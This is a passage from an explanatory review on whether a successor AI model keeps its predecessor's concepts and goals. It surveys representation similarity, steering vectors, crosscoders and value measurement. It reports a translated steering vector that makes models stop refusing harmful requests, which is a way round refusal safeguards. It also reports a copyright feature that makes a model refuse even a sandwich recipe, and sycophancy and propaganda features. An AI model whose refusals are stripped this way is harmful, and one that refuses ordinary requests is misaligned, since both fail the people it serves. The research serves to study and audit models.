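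The choice of layers explains more. A study that reports only the best-matching pair of layers can find agreement anywhere in the two networks and ignores disagreement elsewhere. Usama and Chang averaged over stages, so they could detect disagreement near the output. A vision model and a language model could agree closely in their middle layers, as the other two studies suggest, while two language models diverge once they start to form an answer. Width is a less obvious explanation for the gap between 0.875 and 0.274, because each of these models has the same width throughout. But the inflation also depends on how evenly the activations spread over the available dimensions, which may change from layer to layer, so the gap should be measured again with the correction.

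Gröger et al. and You et al. compared more capable trained models with less capable ones, while Usama and Chang compared trained models with untrained ones. So training could pull networks away from a common random starting point and still leave the best-trained networks closer together than the poorly trained ones.

### Which differences count?

The disagreement is partly about what "the same representation" means. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters state which transformations leave a representation the same. A transformation in this sense changes the numbers in every representation by one rule, such as a rotation. They distinguish three sets of allowed transformations, each of which includes the one before. The two heating controllers show what difference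 the choice makes:

| Transformations that leave a representation the same | What they preserve | Are the two controllers the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting and shifting | Distances | No |
| Also rescaling everything equally | Angles and ratios of distances | No |
| Also stretching some directions more than others | Whatever a weighted sum of the activations can reveal | Yes |

The last answer is yes because we can calculate either network's numbers from the other's. Doubling the new network's first number gives the old network's first number, and their second numbers are equal. The new network's third number always equals its second, so it adds no information.

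The convergence hypothesis runs into trouble if comparisons between networks allow too many transformations or too few. If any stretching is allowed, convergence can become trivial. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure that ignores all such transformations generally cannot tell any two representations apart when the networks have at least as many activations as there are inputs. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, networks have to agree on absolute distances, and Yao and colleagues think that networks with different widths and training objectives generally cannot do so.

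In practice, researchers use measures that fall between these extremes. CKA and neighbour overlap both ignore rotation and equal rescaling but not uneven stretching. Yao and colleagues object that researchers then let the measure define the hypothesis, when they should choose a measure to fit the hypothesis. The result also depends on the inputs, since two networks may group one set of inputs identically and another set differently.

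Stating the allowed transformations would not be enough. CKA, neighbour overlap and You and colleagues' distance-weighted scores all ignore rotation and equal rescaling, yet they gave different answers about convergence. So the hypothesis also has to state whether neighbours or distances should match. Yao and colleagues cover this in their full proposal by asking researchers to name the object they extract from a representation, how they extract it and what they claim about it.

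### Do two systems share a concept?

The same ambiguity affects the claim that a successor still has the concept "occupied". On the most permissive standard, the successor has it if some weighted sum of its activations is high for occupied rooms and low for empty ones. This standard suits an ontology map, which only has to recover the old category from the new representation, but it is easy to meet by accident. With 800 pictures and several thousand activations per picture, a weighted sum can nearly always reproduce any labelling of those pictures, even a random one. To rule this out, developers would have to choose the weights using one set of pictures and test them on another.

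A stricter standard requires the successor to group rooms as the predecessor did. The two controllers pass the permissive test for "person" but fail this one, because the new network represents a person in the armchair most similarly to a dog in the armchair. This difference could affect how the networks handle new cases. Suppose developers teach each network which rooms to heat from a few labelled pictures, and then a toddler climbs into the armchair. If each network extends its lessons to rooms with the most similar representations, the old one would probably treat the toddler like other people, and the new one would probably treat the toddler like the dog.

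Yao and colleagues show that it is sometimes a mistake for developers to apply the strictest standard. Most language models are transformers, which compute how much one word should influence another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, position by position and adding up the results. Doubling the first number in every query and halving the first number in every key leaves these results, and therefore the network's outputs, unchanged, but it changes the angles between the keys. Anyone who defined a concept by those angles would conclude that two networks with identical behaviour had different concepts. Comparing the activations that pass from layer to layer would avoid this problem, because the change does not affect them. Anyone claiming that two networks share a concept therefore also has to specify where in the network the claim applies.

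One objection is that training produces one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that these facts apply only to that set of parameters and the procedure that produced it, and that anyone who wants to generalise has to show that they recur across training runs. The objection is stronger for a handover than for a general theory of representations, because developers want to compare one particular predecessor with one particular successor. But they still need to know whether a difference in angles can affect what either system does.

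As with carbon-14, two networks can also score high while disagreeing about the rare cases that a goal depends on. Each of 1,024 photographs contributes only about a thousandth of the neighbour overlap, so the score would barely change if the networks disagreed completely about a photograph of someone lying motionless under a blanket.

### Models that learned from people

In these studies, vision and language models agree more than chance can explain about which photographs and captions belong together, and they agree more as they become more capable. This is some evidence that a successor trained in the usual way will group familiar things much as its predecessor did. However, the language models in the photograph tests date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest model in Usama and Chang's study has 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the far more capable systems of late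 2026.

All of these models learned from human data, and every language model in the studies was probably trained on much the same encyclopedias and websites. Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that overlap between datasets and between tasks makes representations similar. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis would expect this, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because networks that learned about the same world from different data might also converge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need networks trained mainly on something other than human records, and a way to compare them with ordinary models on inputs that both can process.

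The test inputs have the same limitation. Wikipedia photographs and exam questions cover only things people already have pictures and words for, so they can't show whether two systems group other things alike. If a successor distinguishes states of a house that no person has named, and the test pictures don't show the difference, its similarity table could still match its predecessor's perfectly. None of these studies tested a system whose concepts went beyond human data, so their results do not show whether such a system would keep its predecessor's categories.

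## Can one model's concepts be found inside another model?

A similarity score measures how similarly two networks represent a whole set of inputs, but a goal usually depends on only a few concepts. To check whether a successor still has the goal of keeping occupied rooms warm, developers first have to find the concept "occupied" inside it. Researchers either locate a concept in one network and translate it into the other, or train a single dictionary that describes both networks and look for the concept there.

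### Steering vectors

A common way to locate a concept is to run a network on two sets of inputs, one with the concept and one without, and subtract the average activations. The difference is a steering vector, because adding it to the network's activations pushes the output towards the concept. For activations h and a steering vector v, the usual change is

h′ = h + αv/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α sets the strength.

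In the old heating controller, the two pictures of a person have the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), which average (2, 0). The two pictures of a dog average (−2, 0), so the steering vector for "person rather than dog" is (4, 0). The same calculation in the new controller gives (2, 0, 0). We could have found this vector without showing the new controller any dogs. Only one matrix turns the old controller's activations for the two pictures of a person into the new controller's. It halves the first number and writes the second number twice. Applied to the old activations for the dogs, it gives (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), which match the new controller's activations, and it turns (4, 0) into (2, 0, 0).

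Researchers test real networks the same way. They fit a map on some concepts or texts and then try it on others, because a map, like a weighted sum, can by chance match the examples it was fitted on.

A concept may also have more than one direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the direction that best detects a property with the direction that best produces it, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The property was mainly whether the model would decline to answer a question. The direction that best produced the property was closer to the difference between the model's average activations with and without it than the direction that best detected it was.

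Detecting and steering also need maps in opposite directions. To steer the successor, developers translate the predecessor's vector into the successor's activation space. To detect the predecessor's category in the successor, they translate the successor's activations into the predecessor's space and apply the old detector. This second map is an ontology map, like de Blanc's φ. For the two controllers, a positive first number in the translated activations means "person".

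### From a small model to a large one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant) connects the activations of any two language models that share training data and a tokenizer. A tokenizer is the rule that splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. In their view, such models learn the same underlying features but store different projections of them.

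They tested this on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per layer, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of ordinary text, plus chat transcripts for the versions trained to follow instructions. They then used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a steering vector that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. A vector translated from either model worked as well as the receiving model's own. However, they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, so a single response changed the score by about seven points, and the test could have missed a modest difference. In a second test, which used multiple-choice questions, the larger model's preferences under the translated vector correlated highly with those under its own vector on most tasks.

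In another 2025 study, Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear network, according to Bello and colleagues. Oozeer and colleagues also trained their map on the data from which they took the steering vectors, which made the test easier than one on unfamiliar data.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) started the computation in one model, finished it in another, and measured the average error in predicting the next token. The error was 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. Starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gave 3.08, about the same as the small model alone. Starting in Gemma-2-2B and finishing in Gemma-2-9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

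A linear map from a small model cannot reach every part of a larger one. A linear map from 2,304 numbers can produce at most 2,304 independent directions, which is 64% of those in Gemma-2-9B. In the heating example, every vector we translate from the old controller has equal second and third numbers. If the new controller recorded mould as a difference between those two numbers, no vector from the old controller would translate into "mould".

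How well a concept transfers between models also depends on what kind of concept it is. Chen and colleagues separated structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one for food or animals. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. When they steered Gemma to answer in another language, the translated vector worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more frequent languages. "Occupied" and "safe water" are semantic concepts, so a map's average score is poor evidence that it transfers either one well.

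For models with different architectures, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal (2026), who translated concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. At the best strength for each pair, the translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the receiving model's own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The translated directions' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Since the receiving model's own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, this test could hardly have distinguished a good translation from a bad one.

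### Rotating a concept into another family of models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, obtained clearer results by defining concepts through their effect on the output. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They calculated how small changes to the activations at that layer change the final layer, and averaged this over many passages. The result is a matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, J. If u is the list of weights with which the model scores the word at its output, then the word's vector is

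v = Jᵀu.

Together, these vectors make up what Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space. They used 17 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3) in 56 ordered pairs, each across two families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tried it on 300 others that shared no stem with the first set. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it has much less freedom to fit accidental patterns than an affine map. (If the models have different widths, the rotation acts only on the part of the space that can be matched.)

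They steered the receiving model with the translated vector and, separately, with the model's own vector for the same word, then compared the effects on 2,499 other words. Steering towards "dog", for instance, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The effects of the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words did no better than 0. This is good evidence that models from different families arrange words in similar ways. The result does not depend on J-space, though, since a rotation fitted on ordinary activations reached 0.81.

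J-space made more difference for images. In one experiment, Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a language model that had only read text. They rotated the result into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs. In tests of this kind, Qwen3-VL-2B named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL-2B's own vector and 0% with a shuffled rotation.

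Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. So Murphy and Brostow also used 19 image classifiers that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. They paired these with 23 language models and tested each rotation on 120 categories that they had not used to fit it. They also steered SDXL, an image generator that takes text prompts.

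| What the translated vector had to do | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector | Shuffled or other control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make SDXL draw a different object | 55% | 66% | 89% | At most 0.2% |
| Raise a category's score in an image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| Raise a category's name in a language model, using a classifier's vector | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

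The scores in the last two rows are on a logarithmic scale, where a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 22. All 437 pairs of classifier and language model showed a positive effect in both directions, so the match does not require paired text and images. But the effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiver's own vector, and two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers' scores was shared by closely related categories. With that shared part removed, the target scored higher than all the related categories in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The translation therefore preserves the general kind of thing better than the exact category, which would matter for a goal that treats similar cases differently.

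The agreement also depends on how developers train the models. Image models that learned without labels or text agreed with language models in their activations but not in J-space, where they did worse than models with random layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that agreement in J-space seems to require training that ends in a meaningful output, such as words or named categories. The image classifiers never saw text, but people chose their 1,000 categories. A successor that learned mainly by predicting sensor readings might not agree with its predecessor in J-space.

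Yao and colleagues point out that the angles between a network's concepts can change while its behaviour stays the same. The language models in this study have less of this freedom because they divide each list of activations by its length before using it. Murphy and Brostow show that the next layer can then compensate for a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation with equal rescaling (some models also allow a constant shift). The angles between concepts are therefore determined by what the network computes. Two networks could still differ in these angles, and the experiments measured whether they do.

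The main tests cover only single-token concepts, in models not further trained to follow instructions. Vectors for values such as care or honesty need separate tests, because a vector that makes a model say "elephant" reveals little about how the model would treat elephants.

### One dictionary for two models

Translating a vector requires developers to know which concept they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder lists a network's concepts without being told what they are. It is a small second network that describes each list of activations as a sum of a few features, each of which has its own direction. It works in three steps:

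1. The encoder compares the activations with a pattern for every feature and gives each feature a score.
2. It keeps only the highest scores, often a few hundred out of more than 100,000, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results, plus a constant.

Training adjusts the patterns and directions until the sum is close to the original activations. The dictionary has more features than the network has activations, because networks appear to store more concepts than they have activations. The old heating controller has two activations per picture, but four features describe them well: "person" (2, 0), "dog" (−2, 0), "armchair" (0, 1) and "window" (0, −1). The activations for a dog at the window are (−2, −1), the sum of the "dog" and "window" features.

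A crosscoder extends this to two models, A and B. Its encoder combines the activations of both models on the same text into a single set of feature scores, and it has a separate decoder for each model. Every feature therefore has two directions, one in each model, and training minimises the error for both. Afterwards, researchers can compare the lengths of a feature's directions, using

‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

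A result near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and a result near 0 means that only model B does. Suppose the new controller also detects mould:

| Feature | Direction in the old controller (A) | Direction in the new controller (B) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
| Armchair | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.41 |
| Mould | (0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 |

When the models share a feature such as "person", developers can use its direction in each model to match that concept across the two. If a feature of the predecessor has no counterpart in the successor, a goal stated in terms of that feature might lose its meaning.

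In practice, crosscoders are biased towards shared features. A feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error for both, so training finds shared features first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most weighted towards Llama had on average 11% of their length in Qwen.

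### Features reserved for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training. In the main runs, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and shared the other 90%. Each model's activations are rebuilt using only its own reserved features and the shared ones, so a feature reserved for one model has a length of exactly zero in the other.

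The crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, half from web pages and half from chats. The models split text differently (one might read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9"), so the method matches stretches of text and uses the activations at the end of each stretch. This worked for more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

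Their comparison of Llama with Qwen and a second comparison, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found features that changed behaviour:

| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, which the model otherwise refuses to discuss | A more truthful answer |
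| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give even a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce the protected text, usually with invented content |

Qwen also had narrower features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and for criticism of China's lending. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore the best evidence that the method can reveal a difference nobody was looking for.

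Claude Opus 4.1, an AI model, described each feature from the texts that activated it most, then had to pick out matching texts from a mixture that included random ones. It was right about 88% of the time on average across the dictionary of features. When each model was steered on 30 prompts, each of the two main political features had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Steering on questions about other countries still produced content about China or America, so the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

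To check the results without relying on the crosscoder, they translated a feature's direction into the other model, using the kind of map that Chen and colleagues had developed. They then steered both models and asked Claude to rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. Subtracting the rating from 6 gives an exclusivity score, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. The features in the table all scored 5. Features from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same under both methods.

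In a different test of the dictionary's shared section, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector for sycophancy from Llama, found the ten shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, although no single feature in the dictionary closely matched the Llama vector (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38, where 1 means the same direction).

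### How often is the method wrong?

To measure errors, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed models whose differences they already knew. They generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. The dedicated crosscoder found more of these 102 than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it usually produced more false positives too, because some features in its reserved sections represented shared concepts and others represented no concept at all.

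Jiralerspong and Bricken consider it better for a safety check to raise false alarms than to miss differences, since developers can test a false alarm but will not test a difference that nobody reported. That is reasonable if developers have time to check the alarms. Nobody can calculate the error rate for the real models, because there is no list of their true differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the reserved sections did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They found the differences they report by asking Claude to flag potentially harmful features and then testing some of those. The dictionary also accounts for only about 82% of the variation in the activations, so a concept might lie in the remainder.

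Three runs that differed only in their random starting point gave different lists of features. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all three, while American exceptionalism and the narrower features about China each appeared in two. A developer who ran the comparison once could therefore have missed a real difference.

The method may work worst on the most common kind of successor, a further-trained version of the same model. In preliminary experiments, it had trouble isolating the differences between the two versions. Developers can compare them directly, without translating between architectures, but then they lose the main advantage of the reserved sections.

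### What does a feature in only one model show?

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for siding with the Chinese Communist Party that no linear map matches to a direction in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen does. They explicitly reject the reading that such a one-sided feature is a concept the other model lacks. Llama can presumably describe the party's position on Taiwan, for example. Likewise, the copyright feature probably reflects a rule about when to refuse, not a concept of copyright that the DeepSeek model lacks. For a comparison of goals, such a difference in what the models do with a concept may matter more than a missing concept would.

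One of their examples shows that even a top exclusivity score is weak evidence of a missing concept. A Llama feature for natural water features made Llama talk about floating islands. The translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its output became incoherent, so the feature got the top score of 5. It is hard to believe that Qwen has no concept of an island. More likely, the map failed to translate this direction, as Chen and colleagues found for many semantic features.

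A one-sided feature can also be a special case of a concept that both models have. Suppose both heating controllers recognise people, and the new one also distinguishes people who are asleep. A crosscoder might put "person" in the shared section and "person asleep" in the new controller's section. A goal about occupied rooms could still refer to "person", and the developers would only need to decide whether sleepers count. If the crosscoder instead put "person awake" and "person asleep" in the new controller's section and "person" in the old one's, the controllers would appear to share no concept of people.

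### When dictionaries split and merge concepts

A crosscoder's results depend partly on the size of its dictionary. With only 1% or 3% of features reserved for each model, Jiralerspong and Bricken still found the broad features for China and America but missed some of the narrower ones about China. Qwen was the same in every run, but a larger reserved section had room to describe the same political leaning in more detail. The number of features assigned to only one model is therefore a poor measure of how much two models differ.

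One dictionary may represent a concept with a single feature while another uses several, which researchers call feature splitting. This also happens with sparse autoencoders trained on a single model. If a small dictionary has one feature for "dog" and a large one has a feature for each of 20 breeds, a feature-by-feature comparison would show one lost concept and 20 new ones, even though both dictionaries describe the same network.

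Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) broke down the features of a large dictionary and found, for example, that a feature for Einstein combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found features in larger dictionaries that added information the smaller ones had missed. So a new feature may be a piece of an old one, a combination of several, or a concept the smaller dictionary lacked, and its label alone is not enough to tell which.

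For a goal, the most troublesome effect is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A Is for Absorption* (2025). A general feature stops responding to some of its own cases because a narrower feature has taken them over. This happens because training rewards descriptions with few active features, and one feature that means "occupied by a sleeper" is cheaper than two that mean "occupied" and "asleep". Suppose developers give a warm room the value 2 whenever the "occupied" feature is active, and 0 otherwise:

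| Warm room | Features active in a small dictionary | Value | Features active in a large dictionary | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading | Occupied | 2 | Occupied | 2 |
| Person asleep | Occupied | 2 | Sleeper | 0 |
| Nobody | None | 0 | None | 0 |

The network represents the sleeping person the same way in both cases. A goal stated in terms of the large dictionary would leave that person in the cold, and nobody reading the list of features would see the problem, because the feature would still be labeled "occupied".

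Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random starting point. In one case, dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common. If the predecessor and successor each had their own dictionary, most of the mismatches between the two lists might come from the dictionaries rather than the models. A crosscoder avoids this problem by using one dictionary for both models, but its reserved sections still vary from run to run.

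Developers could estimate how many one-sided features are artefacts by training a dedicated crosscoder on two copies of the same model. The copies are identical, so every active feature in the reserved sections would be a false positive. Developers could then repeat the real comparison with several dictionary sizes and starting points, and give more weight to features that keep appearing.

They can also compare what groups of features detect together. In the example, "occupied" and "sleeper" in the large dictionary together respond to the same rooms as "occupied" in the small one. But to find that combination, someone has to supply a set of rooms, including one with a person asleep, and label each room as occupied or empty. A dictionary can list features that nobody was looking for, but deciding which of them together match the old concept still requires labelled examples of that concept.

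## Can the values of different models be measured on one scale?

Many researchers start from human words to avoid having to decide which features in a dictionary add up to an old concept. They score each model on a fixed list of values, such as honesty, security and kindness, and compare the resulting profiles. A common list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten kinds, including security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. If a predecessor scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for tradition, and its successor scores 0.9 and 0.5, their values look very similar.

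The comparison assumes that each word refers to the same concept in both models. Suppose the predecessor counts an answer as dishonest if it leaves the listener with a false belief, while the successor counts it as dishonest only if it contains a false statement. A tenant asks a letting agent's AI assistant whether a flat is damp. It is, but the assistant replies only that the owner repainted every wall last month, which is true. Only the predecessor would call that reply dishonest, yet both models could give honesty the top score if a researcher asked how important it is.

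People have the same trouble with one another. *Concept Alignment* (2024) gives the example of an adult and a child trying to divide some juice fairly. Young children often think that a tall, narrow glass holds more than a short, wide one containing the same amount, so the adult and child can agree that the shares should be equal but disagree about whether they are. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) analyse the problem for systems that infer a person's goal from her behaviour. If a driver takes the long way round because she doesn't know about a shortcut, a system that assumes she knows about it will infer that she prefers the longer road. They propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

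Even a single model's value profile is a poor guide to its conduct. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave four models dilemmas that people might bring to an adviser. Each model first stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and then wrote the advice. An AI judge labelled the values in the advice. The two sets of labels agreed with a macro-F1 of 0.44 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed labels against false ones. Random labels would have scored about 0.3. Three of the four models scored lower when they reasoned step by step before answering.

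The models may not act on the values they state, but the method may also explain part of the gap. Rakshit and colleagues counted a value as neutral if the judge did not find it in the advice, which lowers agreement for any value a model says it always encourages. The judge may also define "security" differently from the model. The judge matched human labels reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but not well enough to rule out either explanation.

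### Training on one value and measuring the rest

Two models are less likely to match by accident in how a concept relates to other concepts than in what it is called. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such relations among 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Each value is a short description of conduct, such as pointing out obvious flaws when everyone else approves. The researchers trained four open models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on one value at a time and measured how this changed each model's conduct on all 66.

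They tested conduct with 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. An AI judge scored how well the model's action followed each value, and the average over scenarios gave the model an adherence between 0 and 1 for every value. If training on value v₁ changes adherence to value v₂ from a to a′, the effect is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if adherence rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

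A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. For one of the methods, public data had enough examples to train on only 49 of the values, so the matrix of effects has 49 rows and 66 columns. Training on one value changed many others. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 0.33 on the targeted value and 0.18, up or down, on the rest.

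They used two training methods. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns to favour one of two given responses, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate examples. Four models and two methods make eight experiments and eight matrices. To compare two matrices, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank and then calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks. With n numbers and no ties, it equals

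ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. Suppose training on honesty changes four other values by 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05 in one model, and by 0.30, 0.35, 0.05 and −0.20 in another. The first two entries swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The sizes of the effects don't matter.

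Over all 28 pairs of experiments, the average ρ was 0.76, but the average hides a large difference between two groups:

| Pair of experiments | Range of ρ |
|---|---|
| Different models, same training method | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Same model, different training methods | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Different models, different training methods | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The training method and its accompanying data affected how a model changed far more than the choice of model did. Two separate models given the same training changed in nearly the same way, while two copies of one model that learned the same value by different methods were no more alike than unrelated models. Developers often change both the data and the method when they build a successor, so the lower similarity figures are more relevant.

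Liu and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of values. For each value, they computed a steering vector in each model from responses that the model wrote for and against the value. They then compared the models' 66 × 66 tables of similarities between these vectors. The average ρ was 0.84, which they regard as initial evidence that different models share a value space.

The vectors also predicted the effects of training. For the best methods that used activations, the similarity of two values had a correlation of 0.45 with the effect that training on one had on the other. When similarity was measured from the values' written descriptions, the correlation was 0.05. So even within one model, two values with similar descriptions don't necessarily behave similarly, which is a reason to distrust profiles that rely on the words alone.

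The evidence for a shared space is weaker for comparing concepts, because a single model, Qwen-3.6-27B, labelled the preference data, wrote the example responses, generated the scenarios and judged the results. Its understanding of each value therefore affected all eight experiments. If two models began with different ideas of honesty, training on the same examples would have moved both towards Qwen's. The results show that models respond similarly to training from the same teacher model, but a successor with another teacher might draw the boundaries of each value differently.

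The correlation can also be high when one concept has changed. Each value appears in only 65 of the table's 2,145 pairs. If two models matched perfectly on every other pair, but the relations of "honesty" were random in one of them, ρ would still be about 0.97. Developers could detect the change by examining each value's row separately.

The scenarios would show the difference between the two models in the damp flat example, because Liu and colleagues' list happens to have a separate entry for giving accurate overall impressions rather than technically true but misleading answers. If the list had a single entry for honesty, the difference might not have shown up. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios on average, and if the result depended on a misleading truth in 5% of those, the two models' adherence scores would differ by at most 0.05.

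Categories split again when the list of values is larger. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from Claude's conversations into four groups, once using vectors from an Olmo model and once using vectors from a Qwen model. The two models' similarity tables had a correlation of 0.82, but the values in some Qwen groups were spread across several Olmo groups.

### Values in self-written instructions

The researchers chose the values in all these studies. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models supply their own. Each model began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. It could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. Stroganov ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times in each of three modes, for a total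 of 54 runs. He gave the models no goal in the first mode, asked them to make themselves happier in the second, and asked them to make themselves better in the third.

To find the values, Stroganov used the first and last prompts of every run, 102 in all. A language model split each prompt into single statements, labeled each statement as embracing something good or moving away from something bad, and named its theme in its own words. Stroganov then grouped the themes into 21 values. He counted a value as universal if it was embraced in at least five of each model's nine runs.

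Clarity, curiosity and honesty passed. Helpfulness narrowly failed because only four of GPT-4o's runs included it. Safety failed because the models framed it differently. Grok-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 described it as something they valued, while the two Claude models wrote it as a rule to follow, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never named it as a value in nine runs. Stroganov concludes that safety is universal as a behaviour but not as a value that models write for themselves. He cautions that he measured the text of the prompts, not what the models did, so his evidence that the behaviour is universal comes largely from written rules.

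Much of this result depends on how the statements were coded. GPT-4o rarely wrote "honest" or "truth", and Stroganov counted its statements about accuracy and transparency as honesty. That is reasonable, but the assistant's reply about the repainted walls was accurate too. If he had counted accuracy separately, honesty might not have been universal. Likewise, a researcher who compared only embraced values would conclude that Claude Sonnet cares less about safety than Grok, even though the two might refuse exactly the same requests.

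A prompt's wording and the model's behavior did not always change together. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions and kept the vocabulary of the shared values throughout. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's changes, generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts, and had a judge choose between them blind. The judge's choice flipped every time he swapped the order of the answers, so the judge could not tell them apart. Claude Sonnet, by contrast, cut one prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but the model's own tests in more than 15 scenarios found no loss of capability compared with a 50-word version.

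These runs are also an easier case than a handover to a new model. A model that rewrites its instructions keeps the same network, so "honesty" very probably means the same thing to it throughout. Stroganov found that the values drawn from each bare model, before any rewriting, resembled that model's own final prompt more than those of other models, which suggests that the values came from training. If developers copied the final prompt into a newly trained successor, the word "honesty" would carry over, but its meaning would depend on the successor's training.

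### Chinese values in six languages

A related test is whether a value word keeps its meaning when translated between human languages. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied twelve Chinese social values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They had a language model write dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that gives it up, typically for short-term or personal gain. Human reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, and translating these into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic brought the total to 86,400.

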